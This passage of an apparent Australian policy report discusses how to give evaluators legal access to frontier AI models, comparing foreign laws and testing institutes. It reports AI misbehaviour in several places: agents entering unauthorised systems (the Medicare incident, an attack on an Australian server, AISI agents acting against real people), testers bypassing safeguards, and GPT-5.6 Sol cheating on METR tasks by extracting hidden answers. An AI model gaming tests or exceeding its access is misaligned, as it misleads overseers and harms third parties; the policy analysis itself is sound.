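Private evaluation firms could expand faster than a government team, but the regulator would have few to choose from at first. If only two firms were competent to test a model and one already worked for its developer, the regulator would have to use the other or accept the conflict of interest. The Australian AISI could run the classified tests and repeat a sample of the private firms' tests, which would help expose a lenient evaluator.

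The third option is to move the institute's testers into the regulator. Companies would then deal with one office, and the people deciding on penalties could ask the testers what a result meant. The legislation would have to give the regulator the power to test models and transfer the staff to it. It should also put testing and enforcement under separate managers and let companies challenge disputed results before a tribunal. Rules limiting what enforcement staff could see would protect what companies' engineers tell the testers, though engineers might not trust those rules when both groups work for the same regulator.

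Moving the institute's team into a new regulator would probably take the longest to produce a test, because the regulator must first be set up and the team is still recruiting. It would also take the institute's technical staff out of the department they advise. These drawbacks might be acceptable if companies came to ignore a tester without powers, but the government could first try having a regulator act on the institute's findings.

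## Whether developers must give access before release

No Australian law requires a company to let anyone test a model before releasing it. The obligation announced in November could change this, but only if Parliament says when evaluators get access.

Even under a clear statute, frontier developers could launch outside Australia first, because most of them are American or Chinese.

### What a statute would have to say

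The weakest form of the duty would protect people who test products already on sale. The statute would have to override terms of use that let a company close a tester's account. It would probably also need an exception to the computer offences in the Criminal Code, because a prosecutor might treat an attempt to defeat an online service's safeguards as unauthorised access. And it would have to define who counts as a genuine tester, or any hacker could claim the same protection.

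A stronger duty would require developers to give approved evaluators more access than customers get, such as a version without filters, but only after launch. The law would need to set a minimum level of access and a deadline, perhaps ten working days from the regulator's request. Without a deadline, a company could agree to a test but not supply the model until a newer one had replaced it.

A requirement to give access before release is harder to draft, because the law has to define "release". In April 2026 Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview to selected organisations but not to the general public. A definition based on sale to the public would have excluded that model, while one that counted every outside user might cover a trial with three customers.

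The place of release matters too. If the law counts only release in Australia, a company could launch a model in the United States in March, offer it to Australian evaluators in April and still comply. By then, someone abroad could already be using the model to attack an Australian hospital.

Parliament would also have to decide whether the developer must wait for the result. It could let the developer launch once evaluators have had the model for a fixed period. Or it could make the developer wait for their report, but the launch date would then depend on an evaluator who may be short of staff. A compromise would be a wait of, say, 20 working days, after which the developer could launch even if the evaluators had not finished. Developers also update their models often, so Parliament would have to specify how large a change requires a new test.

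The most demanding access requirement would give evaluators an unreleased model with its safeguards removed. The statute would have to specify where the test takes place and who pays if the model leaks or causes damage. Testing on the developer's computers would keep the weights secure, but the developer might be able to watch the evaluators and learn which tests to prepare for.

If the statute only repeats the words "allow independent evaluation", a company could give evaluators access to its model the day after launch and argue that it has complied. Australian courts look first to a law's purpose, but if real doubt remains about a provision that carries a penalty, they can resolve it in the defendant's favour.

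### What foreign laws require

The European Union's AI Act lets regulators demand access to models. Developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning the most capable ones, must evaluate these models themselves. The AI Office can run its own evaluation if the developer's documents are insufficient or if it needs to investigate a serious risk. It can request access through the model's programming interface or by other technical means, including source code. The European Commission can fine a company that refuses.

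This power is weaker before release because the Act largely exempts research, testing and development done before a model goes on the market. However, a developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of a model meeting the criteria for systemic risk, or of learning that it will. The Act presumes that a model meets these criteria if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations. Developers may therefore have to notify the Commission well before release, and Australia could use a similar threshold to start a notice period.

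The EU's code of practice goes further on timing. Companies that sign its safety chapter agree to have independent outside evaluators test a model before release. The two main exceptions are when the model is about as safe as one that has already been through the process, and when the company searches properly but finds no qualified evaluator. After release, signatories agree to give independent evaluators free access to the model's most capable version, including a version with the fewest safeguards. They also agree not to take action against people who test in good faith.

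The code is voluntary, and a company can show in other ways that it complies with the Act. Meta declined to sign in 2025. The exception for a shortage of evaluators would be a poor one for Australia to copy, because the country has so few people who can evaluate models that a company might be able to rely on the exception every time.

American state laws rely mostly on disclosure. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and to report how far outside evaluators were involved by the time they release a new frontier model. A company can comply by truthfully reporting that none were involved. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, takes a similar approach but requires faster incident reporting and creates a new office to oversee it.

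President Biden's 2023 executive order required developers of the largest models to report the results of their own safety tests to the US government. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. That September, Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which would set up a testing programme in the Department of Energy and bar developers from deploying an advanced model unless they took part.

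| Law or proposal | Who tests | When | If the company refuses |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | the developer; the AI Office or its experts can also test | AI Office: mainly after release | fine of up to 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| EU code of practice | independent evaluators, with exceptions | before and after release | no separate fine, but it must show compliance with the Act another way |
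| California SB 53 | the developer | before or at release | no penalty for turning evaluators away; up to US$1 million for breaking the disclosure rules |
| New York RAISE Act | the developer | before or at release, from 2027 | no penalty for turning evaluators away; up to US$1 million for a first breach of the Act, then US$3 million |
| Hawley–Blumenthal bill | a federal programme | before deployment | at least US$1 million a day |

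An Australian duty to give evaluators access before release would therefore go beyond the two state laws and, in timing, beyond the AI Office's powers. The EU code is the closest precedent, and the companies that signed it have already agreed to the principle of pre-release access.

### Britain's missing power

Britain has a well-funded testing institute but no law that requires companies to give the institute access to their models. *Guardrails for growth*, a report by British MPs on the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee published eight days after Albanese's announcement, lists the lack of statutory powers for model access among ten gaps in the country's arrangements. It warns that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee access to new models before release. The other gaps include a lack of independent verification of safety claims, controls on internal deployment, safety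 evidence before release, and power to stop a deployment.

The committee did not think filling one of these gaps would be enough. It suggested combining targeted legislation with a statutory duty to prevent harm, digital rights, criminal penalties for misuse and an international convention. It also acknowledged that most leading developers are headquartered in the United States and China, outside Britain's jurisdiction.

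The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research group, had complained about the same gap in July 2026. It called for a regulator that could compel access for testing, set conditions for release and intervene when it found harm, according to MLex's *UK AI model testing leaves regulatory enforcement gap, says top research group* (2026).

Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence*, a record of a House of Lords debate in June, shows why access before release may not be enough. A peer said that UK AISI had found ways round the safeguards of Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos before their launch, including some that could yield instructions for making dangerous substances, and that Anthropic had released the model anyway. The minister confirmed that the institute had tested both before launch. Anthropic may have fixed the faults before release, but UK AISI had no power to delay the release if it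 had not.

The voluntary system is also hard for outsiders to check. In January 2026 a parliamentarian asked whether OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta had given UK AISI the same early access that Google DeepMind gave for Gemini 3. The minister, Kanishka Narayan, replied that the government does not give a "running commentary" on models being tested, according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Australia could avoid this problem by requiring the regulator to publish each year which companies had provided models before release and which had not.

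The British government's position has changed during the year. In another answer that month, also on Parallel Parliament, Narayan said AI should be regulated "at the point of use", which leaves little room for a check before release. By September, in a letter to the committee's chair, Liam Byrne, Narayan (2026) was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration". In October, according to the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026), he promised to "legislate wherever necessary" and told companies not to release systems whose risks they could not control.

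The UK government then tabled an amendment to its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill on 19 October. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, argues that it would give ministers very broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, test their models and punish those that refuse. On her reading, the law could cover a developer as a critical supplier if an energy company or data centre used its model. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* describes a narrower aim of finding out how AI cyber incidents happen and preventing repeats, with secondary legislation and consultation to follow.

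Smith criticises the amendment and has reason to stress its widest reading. But both accounts could be accurate, since a government can take a broad power and say it intends to use it narrowly. The Commons considered the Lords' amendments on 24 November, and four days later Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026) still described the bill as proposed legislation.

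On 30 November Prime Minister Andy Burnham gave MPs four principles for AI, including that independent experts should be able to check how developers manage risks. He said these experts might work inside the laboratories, according to the transcript in Byrne's (2026) *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham*. Burnham added that people at the leading companies had told him intervention was needed. Byrne was less sure that the companies would cooperate, and complained that Anthropic had recently redacted much of an evaluator's published evidence on how the company uses AI to keep AI safe.

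A week later, Business Secretary Jonathan Reynolds told the BBC that a British AI law could cut the country off from the newest models, as Constantin reports in *Reynolds says UK AI law is ‘not something any one country could pass’* (2026). If British ministers worry about this, Australia has even more reason to, because its market is much smaller.

### Jurisdiction over foreign companies

Australia can legally regulate a company in California because the Constitution lets Parliament make laws about "foreign corporations" and Parliament can legislate for conduct outside the country. The duty's reach will depend on how the drafters define "operate".

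Courts have read similar words fairly broadly. In 2022 the Full Federal Court found a prima facie case that Facebook's American parent carried on business in Australia, partly because it placed cookies on Australians' devices. A frontier company that sells subscriptions to Australians would find it harder than Facebook's parent did to argue that it does no business in Australia. To avoid years of litigation, Parliament could define operating as making a model available to people in Australia, whether or not the company has an office there.

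Two disputes with the social media company X suggest how courts might treat an order about an AI model. In 2024 the Federal Court declined to extend a temporary order requiring X to hide a video of a stabbing from users worldwide. X had already blocked the video in Australia. But the courts held that X had to answer a notice in which the eSafety Commissioner asked how it dealt with child abuse material. A demand for access as a condition of selling in Australia is more like that notice. Courts would probably resist an order to halt a launch in every country, as they did the worldwide block.

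Winning in an Australian court does not guarantee payment, because American courts generally refuse to enforce other countries' fines. Australia could pursue a company's local assets or the money its customers pay. If those ran out, the regulator would have to ask Parliament for the power to block the service, which would harm every Australian who used it.

A developer may also have to obey its own government. In July, British MPs argued that recent American restrictions showed how foreign powers could remove access to key technologies, according to Times Higher Education's *UK scientists at risk of losing AI access ‘at a whim’* (2026). If the American government forbade a developer to send an unreleased model abroad, fining the developer would not get Australia the model. The statute could instead accept tests that Australian staff run in the United States, if the American government agreed.

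### The bargaining power Australia has

Australia's most direct leverage over developers is its power to decide whether they can sell there. The law firm Clayton Utz, in *From Principles to Power Points*, read Albanese's July speech as a clear signal that access to the Australian market would come with conditions. Such conditions work only if developers would rather meet them than stay out of the market.

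Smith reports that the Centre for the Governance of AI found developers delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in Britain and 11% in the EU, compared with the United States. She attributes this to regulatory friction. But Britain had no law compelling access to models, so such a law cannot explain the 7% there. The EU has the AI Act, but its rate was only four percentage points higher, and privacy and competition rules may account for part of that difference.

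These figures suggest that most releases would reach Australia on time even with a stricter law. They are weaker evidence of what would happen under a rule that makes companies wait, because neither Britain nor the EU has imposed one. They also combine short delays with releases that never came. The EU has about 450 million people, compared with Australia's roughly 28 million, so a company gives up a much larger market by staying out of Europe.

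A delay would also leave Australian defenders without the newest tools. Smith points to a flaw that someone used OpenAI's tools to find in PHP, a programming language that experts estimate 70% of websites use. The law could reduce this disadvantage by letting approved security teams use a model during its evaluation.

Government purchasing rules would put less pressure on developers, but ministers could use them without waiting for a new law. Departments could refuse to buy a model unless its developer had given the Australian AISI access before release. A developer that did not give access would lose government contracts, but private customers could still use its model. The rule would give companies with little government business no reason to cooperate, and departments would have to be willing to go without a popular tool.

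Australia could extend the same condition to essential services. Its Security of Critical Infrastructure Act already covers eleven sectors, including energy and health care. Parliament could bar operators in these sectors from connecting an unevaluated frontier model to important systems. On Smith's reading, the British amendment would similarly reach developers through the operators they supply. The regulator would then deal with Australian companies it can inspect, such as power companies. The drawback is that these operators would bear the consequences if a developer in California decided not to have its model evaluated.

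The government can offer benefits to data centre projects as well as withhold them. Its plans include fast-tracked approvals, according to White & Case, and it could reserve these for projects whose main customers accept evaluation. In December 2025 OpenAI signed a memorandum with the Australian company NEXTDC to plan a $7 billion site in Sydney. A developer that wants computing power soon may accept an inconvenient condition in return for faster approval.

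This leverage is strongest before construction starts, which supports Senator Pocock's case for settling the rules first. It is limited, however, because hosting data centres does not give a country control of the models that run in them. Researchers at Oxford told the British Parliament in July that servers in British data centres "could become unusable" if foreign companies or their governments restricted access to AI, according to the Oxford Martin School's *Oxford researchers warn Parliament that the UK cannot rely on access to the world's most advanced AI*.

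Training sites might give Australia more influence than ordinary data centres, because a company that trains a model in Australia has the unreleased version there. The Joint Select Committee's proposal would make early access a condition of training in Australia. But companies can train models wherever there is enough power and hardware, so Australia would need to offer something that competing sites do not.

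Anna-Maria Arabia, chief executive of the Australian Academy of Science, argues that the regulator can work only if Australia joins the frontier supply chain, which includes the chips, energy, computing power and research that go into a model. There is a good case for her view, since a company will listen more carefully to a country that supplies something it needs. But Australia would have to supply something scarce. A developer can replace a data centre more easily than a rare scientific skill, and building such skills takes longer than passing a bill.

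The Oxford researchers propose that middle powers develop advanced AI together through a consortium modelled on the European physics laboratory CERN and the aircraft maker Airbus. They mention Canada, France, Japan and South Korea as partners. A share in such a project would give Australia a model it could examine on its own terms, but would not give it access to other developers' models.

Australia could gain influence sooner by asking for the same access as other countries. A company can easily postpone a launch in Australia alone, but it would lose much more by postponing in Australia, Britain, Canada and the EU together. Reynolds' remark that no one country could pass an AI law is an argument for acting jointly, and Byrne's committee has called for evidence on a global convention during Britain's G20 presidency in 2027. But a convention could take years, so Australia could legislate its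 own duty first and let the regulator adjust the procedures later to match those of its partners.

None of these measures seems strong enough to make every company cooperate. Australia would do best to begin with those that do little harm to Australians, such as publicly reporting a company's refusal and then suspending its government contracts. Fines could follow, and a ban on the model should be the last resort.

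### Access by agreement

Australia already has some access to AI companies without a law requiring it. At the end of March 2026, the government and Anthropic signed a memorandum of understanding under which Anthropic is to share findings about its models' abilities and risks with the Australian AISI and take part in joint safety evaluations. The Attorney-General's Department said the institute had begun safety testing of frontier AI systems by July, but did not say whether the systems were unreleased or what access the developers had given.

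A joint evaluation could take place after launch, when testing the model needs no special access, and still satisfy the memorandum. Anthropic could probably also decline a particular test without a penalty, since memorandums like this rarely bind the parties.

Agreements can still help the drafters. A few trial evaluations would show how long the security arrangements take, which documents testers need and how often a developer changes a model during the test. The government could then write the duty around problems it has met. It could also make the best terms of existing agreements a legal minimum, so that no company could gain an advantage by offering less.

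### Models that companies use internally

A duty that begins at release would miss a model that the developer only uses itself, like the one behind the Medicare incident. Parliament would have to choose an earlier event. It could require access:

- when training passes a set amount of computing power;
- before a company first lets the model act on the open internet;
- before staff begin using it widely in their work;
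- at regular intervals while internal use continues.

Computing power is the easiest of these to measure, but it is an unreliable guide to danger. Developers find ways to get more ability from the same computation, and new tools can make a model more dangerous. The start of internet access is closer to the risk to Australia, because an agent in California can then reach a server in Canberra. But a company might connect hundreds of experimental versions to the internet in a year, so evaluators could examine only the most capable ones and the main changes in how the company uses them.

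California's SB 53 is lighter. It requires large developers to send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. The company makes the assessment itself, so an official who reads only the summary will not find a danger the company missed. Australia could require the same summaries and add a power to send in evaluators if a summary showed cause for concern.

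Jurisdiction is also harder to argue before release. A company might accept that Australia can set conditions for a product sold to Australians, but object to an inspection of experiments in San Francisco. Australia has a reasonable answer if the experiments involve the open internet, because its computer crime laws already cover conduct abroad that has a result in Australia, such as an agent's intrusion into an Australian server. Its claim is much weaker for a model on a closed network, and it might have to rely on the developer's home government.

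### Open-weight models

Developers of open-weight models publish the weights for anyone to download. If evaluators find a fault in an ordinary commercial model after release, its developer can change the filters or withdraw the service. The developer of an open-weight model cannot recall copies that people have already downloaded, and those people can retrain the model to remove its refusals.

After an open-weight model is released, the Australian AISI could download the weights and test them without anyone's permission. Its results could warn hospitals and network defenders, but they could not undo the release. The British MPs' list of gaps includes a separate item on stronger safeguards for irreversible release. The MPs noted that Chinese developers are producing more and more open-weight models, whose low price and easy access will probably speed their spread.

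For open-weight models, a statute would need to require access before publication and a longer testing period. Evaluators should try to retrain the model, as an attacker would, because its original refusals would be a poor guide to what people could do with it a week after release. Requiring the developer to wait for the results is also easier to justify for an open-weight model than for a commercial service, because the developer cannot undo the release.

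Enforcement would be difficult. A Chinese laboratory that publishes weights on a foreign website may have no Australian office, customers or income, and so may not "operate" in Australia under the planned law. Parliament could define operating to include publishing weights that Australians can download, but it would have few ways to penalise such a laboratory. It could more easily regulate the Australian cloud companies that host the model and the essential services that use it, though neither rule would cover people who run the model on their own computers.

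## How far Australia can rely on institutes abroad

Australia could learn a lot about a frontier model from the British or American government's findings. UK AISI and CAISI both test models before release, which the Australian AISI has yet to show it can do alone. But both institutes need the developers' consent, and in September 2026 the White House interrupted UK AISI's access by asking two companies to hold back their new models.

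### How the two institutes obtain and test models

UK AISI, a directorate of Britain's science department, relies on developers' goodwill and often gets little time with a model. It had four days with GPT-6.2 Astra, about a week before launch. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) credits UK AISI's pre-release tests with identifying dozens of vulnerabilities. When a developer fixes one before launch, Australians benefit too, even if their government is never told about it.

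UK AISI publishes some of its results, such as those from its Zero Energy cyber range, usually after the model is on sale. It also studies models that are already public, and found that the open-weight models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro did about as well on cyber tasks as leading closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap had been six to ten months through most of 2025. Australian officials can use that finding immediately, because it means that a hacking ability that only one closely guarded model has in May may be free to download by December. The institute withholds other information, including the details of how its testers get round a model's safeguards, and British ministers won't say which unreleased models it has.

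CAISI, part of the American standards agency NIST, also works through voluntary agreements. It announced the first two, with Anthropic and OpenAI, in August 2024, and later renegotiated them to reflect the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk. In May 2026 it added agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* reports that the centre had by then completed more than 40 evaluations, some on advanced models that were still unreleased. Developers often supply versions with reduced safeguards or none, and the agreements allow for testing in classified facilities. NIST did not name the unreleased models or give a minimum period for testing before a launch.

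The law firm DWT (2026) says the centre focuses on national security risks, especially cyber attacks and biological and chemical weapons. By November NIST was calling it CAISSI. This apparently stands for the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, a name UK AISI had used in October.

An Australian regulator that received an American test result might not know the rules behind it. A US presidential order asks companies to share previews of powerful models with the government before release, and officials finalised a voluntary testing framework in August. A month later the White House had still not published the framework, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

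The two institutes sometimes publish together. In July they released *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (NIST, 2026), on a model from the Chinese company Moonshot. One of the tests, ExploitBench, measures whether a model can turn a known software flaw into a working attack. So two governments can test the same model and agree on a public report, though doing so was probably easier in this case because the developer was Chinese and neither government had to protect a domestic company's secrets.

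### The interruption in September

By 9 September Anthropic had withheld Claude Mythos 5.1 from UK AISI. According to Kelly (2026), in *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, this was the first time the institute had missed the pre-release tests of an Anthropic model. Anthropic said the model was available only to a set of American organisations and that it was working with the US government to widen access.

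The explanation came on 24 September, when Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give new models to the British institute until American agencies had tested them. The White House wanted to secure American systems before sharing the models with partners. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) says a British official confirmed Politico's report the next day. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) identifies the affected models as Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, which the companies had launched on 22 September.

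The administration then changed its mind, *The Straits Times* reported on 12 October, citing the *Telegraph* (*US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models*, 2026). Butcher (2026), in *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban*, adds that the reversal covered Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and that the British AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, had lobbied for it privately.

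Cavanaugh and Camilleri put the interruption to Britain's access at 17 days, though for Mythos 5.1 it lasted at least a month. Even 17 days is a long time when a test takes four days. Britain lost access despite having the best-funded institute of its kind and a minister who could raise the matter in Washington. A country that relied on British results would have lost them at the same time, and could only have waited for Britain to regain access.

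UK AISI had also paused its highest-risk cyber tests after its agents acted against real people during a cyber evaluation. UK AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that it resumed most evaluation work around the start of October, after tightening internet access, setting up live monitoring and reconsidering the design of its tests. The pause was responsible, but it meant that for part of September Britain could not have run its most dangerous cyber tests on a new Anthropic model, even with Anthropic's help.

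### What the agreement with Britain covers

Narayan and Andrew Charlton, Australia's assistant minister for technology, signed a memorandum of understanding in Canberra on 25 May 2026. According to Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Overview of the memorandum of understanding on artificial intelligence safety and security* (2026), the two countries aim to:

- share information and expertise on emerging AI capabilities and risks, and on good practice in testing;
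- conduct joint research, including on ways to measure, test and manage risks;
- support the work of the Network.

The UK Government also expects the two institutes to share research findings. Neither government's summary mentions sharing test results for particular models or jointly testing models before release. "Information" on capabilities could include test results, and joint research could include joint tests. But UK AISI receives unreleased models on terms agreed with their developers, and would probably need a developer's consent to share its findings with Australia.

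The *Memorandum of understanding on artificial intelligence safety collaboration between Australia and Canada* (Department of Industry, Science and Resources, 2026), published in March, allows the two countries to exchange information on evaluations and gives them 180 days to write a joint work plan. It does not authorise them to share classified material. Each country must treat what it receives as confidential and try to give the other reasonable notice before disclosing it. The memorandum provides no money and creates no legal rights, and either country can leave with six months' notice.

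If the British agreement has similar terms, it is well suited to training staff and comparing methods, but it would be a poor basis for fining a company because the regulator could not insist on seeing the evidence.

### The Network and its joint exercises

The Network gives Australia a wider group of partners. Its other members are Britain, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea and the United States. The members first met in San Francisco in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. Australia joined as a founding member a year before it announced its own institute.

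In December 2025 the Network's members replaced "AI Safety Institutes" in its name with "Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science", and Britain became the coordinator. The new name suits the Network's work of improving testing methods. It does not approve models or set binding rules for its members. This modest aim may help the Network last, since governments that disagree about regulating AI can still agree on how to score a test.

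The members have run three joint exercises. In the first, a pilot in November 2024, American, British and Singaporean testers tried shared methods on one of Meta's Llama models. They tested its academic knowledge, its performance in several languages, and how often its answers to questions about a text included made-up information.

The second, in early 2025, matters more to Australia. Singapore, Japan and Britain led it, and the Department of Industry, Science and Resources lists the other participants as Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Kenya and South Korea. The participants tested whether models that seem safe in English are also safe in other languages. They translated more than 6,000 prompts and gave them to two open-weight models in ten languages: Cantonese, English, Farsi, French, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Malay, Mandarin and Telugu. The prompts covered privacy, violent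 crime, non-violent crime, intellectual property and attempts to get round the models' safeguards. Both people and a language model marked the answers.

The safeguards' effectiveness varied by language and type of harm. The automated marker's reliability also varied when the teams compared it with human markers. A foreign institute that tests only in English and relies on automated marking could therefore miss faults that affect Australians who use a model in another language.

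The teams also learned that literal translation is not enough. If a slang word for a drug means nothing in Kiswahili, the model will give a harmless answer, and testers may wrongly conclude that its safeguards worked. The exercise is only a rough guide to today's products, because both models are now old and neither was a leading commercial system.

The third exercise, later in 2025, tested agents. Singapore led the work on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and Britain led on cyber security. The participants concentrated more on problems of method than on the scores because agent testing was so new. This was sensible, but it means none of the three exercises produced a finding about a current frontier model that an Australian regulator could act on.

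### The case for accepting foreign results

If Australia's few specialists repeat a test that Britain has done properly, they learn little new about the model and have less time for questions nobody has studied.

Developers' time is also limited. If each of the Network's ten members wanted a week with a model before launch, consecutive tests would take ten weeks, and a company may release several models in a season. A company might refuse ten separate evaluations but accept one thorough evaluation whose results several governments could use.

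Security is another reason to share, because each extra institute that holds a version of the model without safeguards is another place where it could leak or accidentally attack someone.

A developer usually offers the same underlying model everywhere, so a finding about what it can do applies everywhere. If a model can break into a hardened network in a British laboratory, Australian network defenders should assume that it can do the same to them. Other kinds of finding depend more on local conditions:

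| Foreign result | What Australia could take from it | What it would still have to check |
|---|---|---|
| The model can do something dangerous | the same version can do it here | whether the version on sale is the one tested |
| The safeguards stopped most attacks | the developer can build good safeguards | whether Australian customers get the same ones, and whether they work in other languages |
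| The agent rarely misbehaved | its conduct in those test situations | its conduct on Australian websites and systems |
| The company's internal controls are sound | the same controls protect Australians | what evidence the auditor saw, and whether anything has changed |

### Where foreign results fall short

The most useful results may also be the most confidential. UK AISI can publish a report on a model that anyone can download, but Australia would most want to know about a dangerous unreleased model, which CAISI may have examined in a classified facility. Australian officials with the right clearances might get a private briefing, but they might not be free to share it with a hospital or the developer's Australian customers.

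Parliament could address part of this problem by using the planned law to require frontier companies that operate in Australia to let foreign evaluators share their reports with the Australian regulator. This would place almost no burden on companies and would remove one common excuse for not sharing. It could not override another government's secrecy, so it would help more with UK AISI's ordinary reports than with CAISI's classified work.

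Foreign institutes also choose their tests to suit their own governments. In September the White House put the security of American systems ahead of its partners' testing, as any government might. CAISI's agreements are also meant to inform Washington about international competition in AI, which is less useful to Australia. In July, *The White House is now deciding who gets access* (Constantin 2026) described the American government as deciding which companies could use new frontier models. If so, it can probably also influence which foreign officials see the test results. British priorities are closer to Australia's, but British ministers also want AI investment and may prefer not to embarrass a company that Australia would like to question.

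Foreign evaluators also design tests around conditions in their own countries, so even a sound test can miss problems that matter in Australia. A British evaluator has no particular reason to test how an agent behaves when an Australian Medicare website blocks it. A chatbot that passes an American test for handling medical emergencies might tell an Australian to ring 911 instead of 000.

A foreign report has no legal force in Australia unless Parliament gives it some. UK AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) states that it does not seek to impose requirements on developers, so the institute issues no approvals or refusals that Australia could adopt. If the Australian regulator relied on a British test to penalise a company, the company could challenge the method and ask for the test records. Australian courts generally expect an expert witness to explain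 how the facts lead to the conclusion, so someone from the British institute might have to give evidence. A developer could respond by giving the institute less access next time.

### What recognition requires in medicines

Australia's medicines regulator, the Therapeutic Goods Administration (TGA), can already rely on assessments done abroad. A company applying to sell a new drug in Australia can ask the TGA to use one from a comparable overseas regulator, such as those of Britain, Canada, the European Union or the United States. For a drug that qualifies for the quickest route, the TGA aims to decide in 120 working days, compared with 255 for a full assessment.

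This works partly because the regulators use similar methods. Drug companies test their products under international guidelines and submit the evidence in a common format, so an assessor in Canberra can follow a report written in London. AI evaluators are starting to share methods too. Cavanaugh and Camilleri note that several national institutes, including the American one, use Inspect, UK AISI's free software for running tests. With the same tasks and settings, an Australian team could rerun a British test and see whether it got the same result. The Network's guidance on automated evaluation should also make reports easier to compare.

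The TGA also requires the company to supply the overseas regulator's full assessment reports, not just a certificate, and to show that the Australian product is the same as the one assessed overseas. For an AI model, the equivalent would be the evaluator's complete report, the exact version and settings tested, and a sample of the records from the runs. Without these, Australian officials could not tell whether a model scored low because it was weak or because the testers had too little time.

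The TGA can still refuse, because it makes its own decision about each drug, and it can ask further questions if Australian patients or medical practice differ. Australia keeps full mutual recognition, which goes further, for narrower matters. Under an agreement in force since 1999, for example, Australia and the European Union accept each other's inspections of medicine factories. An AI law could follow the TGA's more cautious model by letting the regulator accept a foreign evaluation in place of an Australian one while keeping the power to order its own.

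The comparison with medicines fails in three ways. UK AISI sees only what a developer chooses to show it, whereas a drug company must hand over its evidence to sell a drug. A developer may also change a model or its filters within weeks of a test, while an approved tablet is chemically the same a year later. Finally, a medicine mainly harms the people who take it, but an AI agent can attack an Australian server from a country where Australia's regulator has no say over its use, as an OpenAI agent did in June.

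Institutes abroad should also be able to rely on Australia's results, but Australia does not yet have many to offer. A small Australian AISI could do one part of a joint evaluation well in return for a share of the results. The medicines regulators of Australia, Britain, Canada, Singapore and Switzerland already divide up the assessment of some new drugs in this way. One agency might study the manufacturing data while another studies the clinical trials, and each country then makes its own decision.

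### What Australia could test that others do not

The most obvious first step for the Australian AISI is to test for the kind of failure that led to the reforms. It could build copies of government websites, with invented records, and give an agent a research task that it can't finish without entering areas it isn't allowed to access. Services Australia knows its own systems and could help make the copies realistic. The tests would have to run on a closed network so that the agent couldn't reach real systems and cause another incident. Other countries would be interested in the results, since their governments run similar websites.

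Languages are another gap. The Network's multilingual exercise included Mandarin and Cantonese, which many Australians speak, but left out Arabic and Vietnamese, which are among the most common languages in Australian homes after English and Mandarin. It also left out every Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander language. Kriol, spoken across much of northern Australia, would make a particularly good test, because many of its words come from English and a model may misinterpret them as English. The institute would need to pay speakers to write and mark the questions, and to ask communities how it may use their language, work that few foreign institutes are likely to do.

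Australia also has a special interest in diseases of animals and crops. American testing concentrates on national security, and an evaluator worried about mass casualties will naturally start with human disease. But Australia is a large exporter of meat and wool, and an outbreak of foot-and-mouth disease could cost it tens of billions of dollars without making anyone ill. CSIRO runs a high-security animal disease laboratory in Geelong, whose scientists could judge whether a model's answers would help someone spread an infection. The institute would have to keep most of the details secret, but it could share them with trusted partners.

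Australia can also influence the tests that others run. The American centre is taking comments until 22 February 2027 on NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), its draft guidance on measuring how much more people can do with advanced AI. A good submission might take a few specialists a few weeks. If it persuaded the centre to include agricultural threats, Australia would get some of the tests it needs without running them itself.

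## How much an evaluation can prove, and what should follow from it

A careful, honest evaluation can still produce a number that a regulator can't use. In June 2026 METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on more than 100 coding tasks, which take people between a few minutes and a day, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*. METR wanted to estimate the length of task the model could complete half the time, but the model often cheated, for example by extracting hidden source code that gave the expected answer. METR (2026) estimates 11.3 hours if cheating counts as failure, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 40 hours, and more than 270 hours if it counts as success, which is far longer than any task in the test.

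METR normally counts cheating as failure. The lower score that results is the better guide to how well a model performs without cheating, but the ability to get answers by attacking the test should also worry a regulator. NIST warns that cheating may become a bigger problem if more capable models are also better at finding new ways to do it.

### Why a result can mislead

Weak elicitation makes a model look safer than it is. In a public contest in November 2026, 4,508 people sent 5.7 million messages trying to break the safeguards of 26 models, according to Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*. They found 157,308 breaks, but only 1,179 people found any. If a regulator had hired one participant at random, that person would probably have found none. Many of those who found none may have given up quickly, which strengthens the case for asking how hard a tester tried.

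Defenders of testing reply that it is worth measuring how much effort an attack takes. The UK government reports that the time UK AISI's testers needed to find a "universal jailbreak", a general way round a model's safety rules, rose from minutes to several hours between model generations. Every system remained vulnerable, but a regulator can still use the finding that an attacker's work increased roughly 40-fold.

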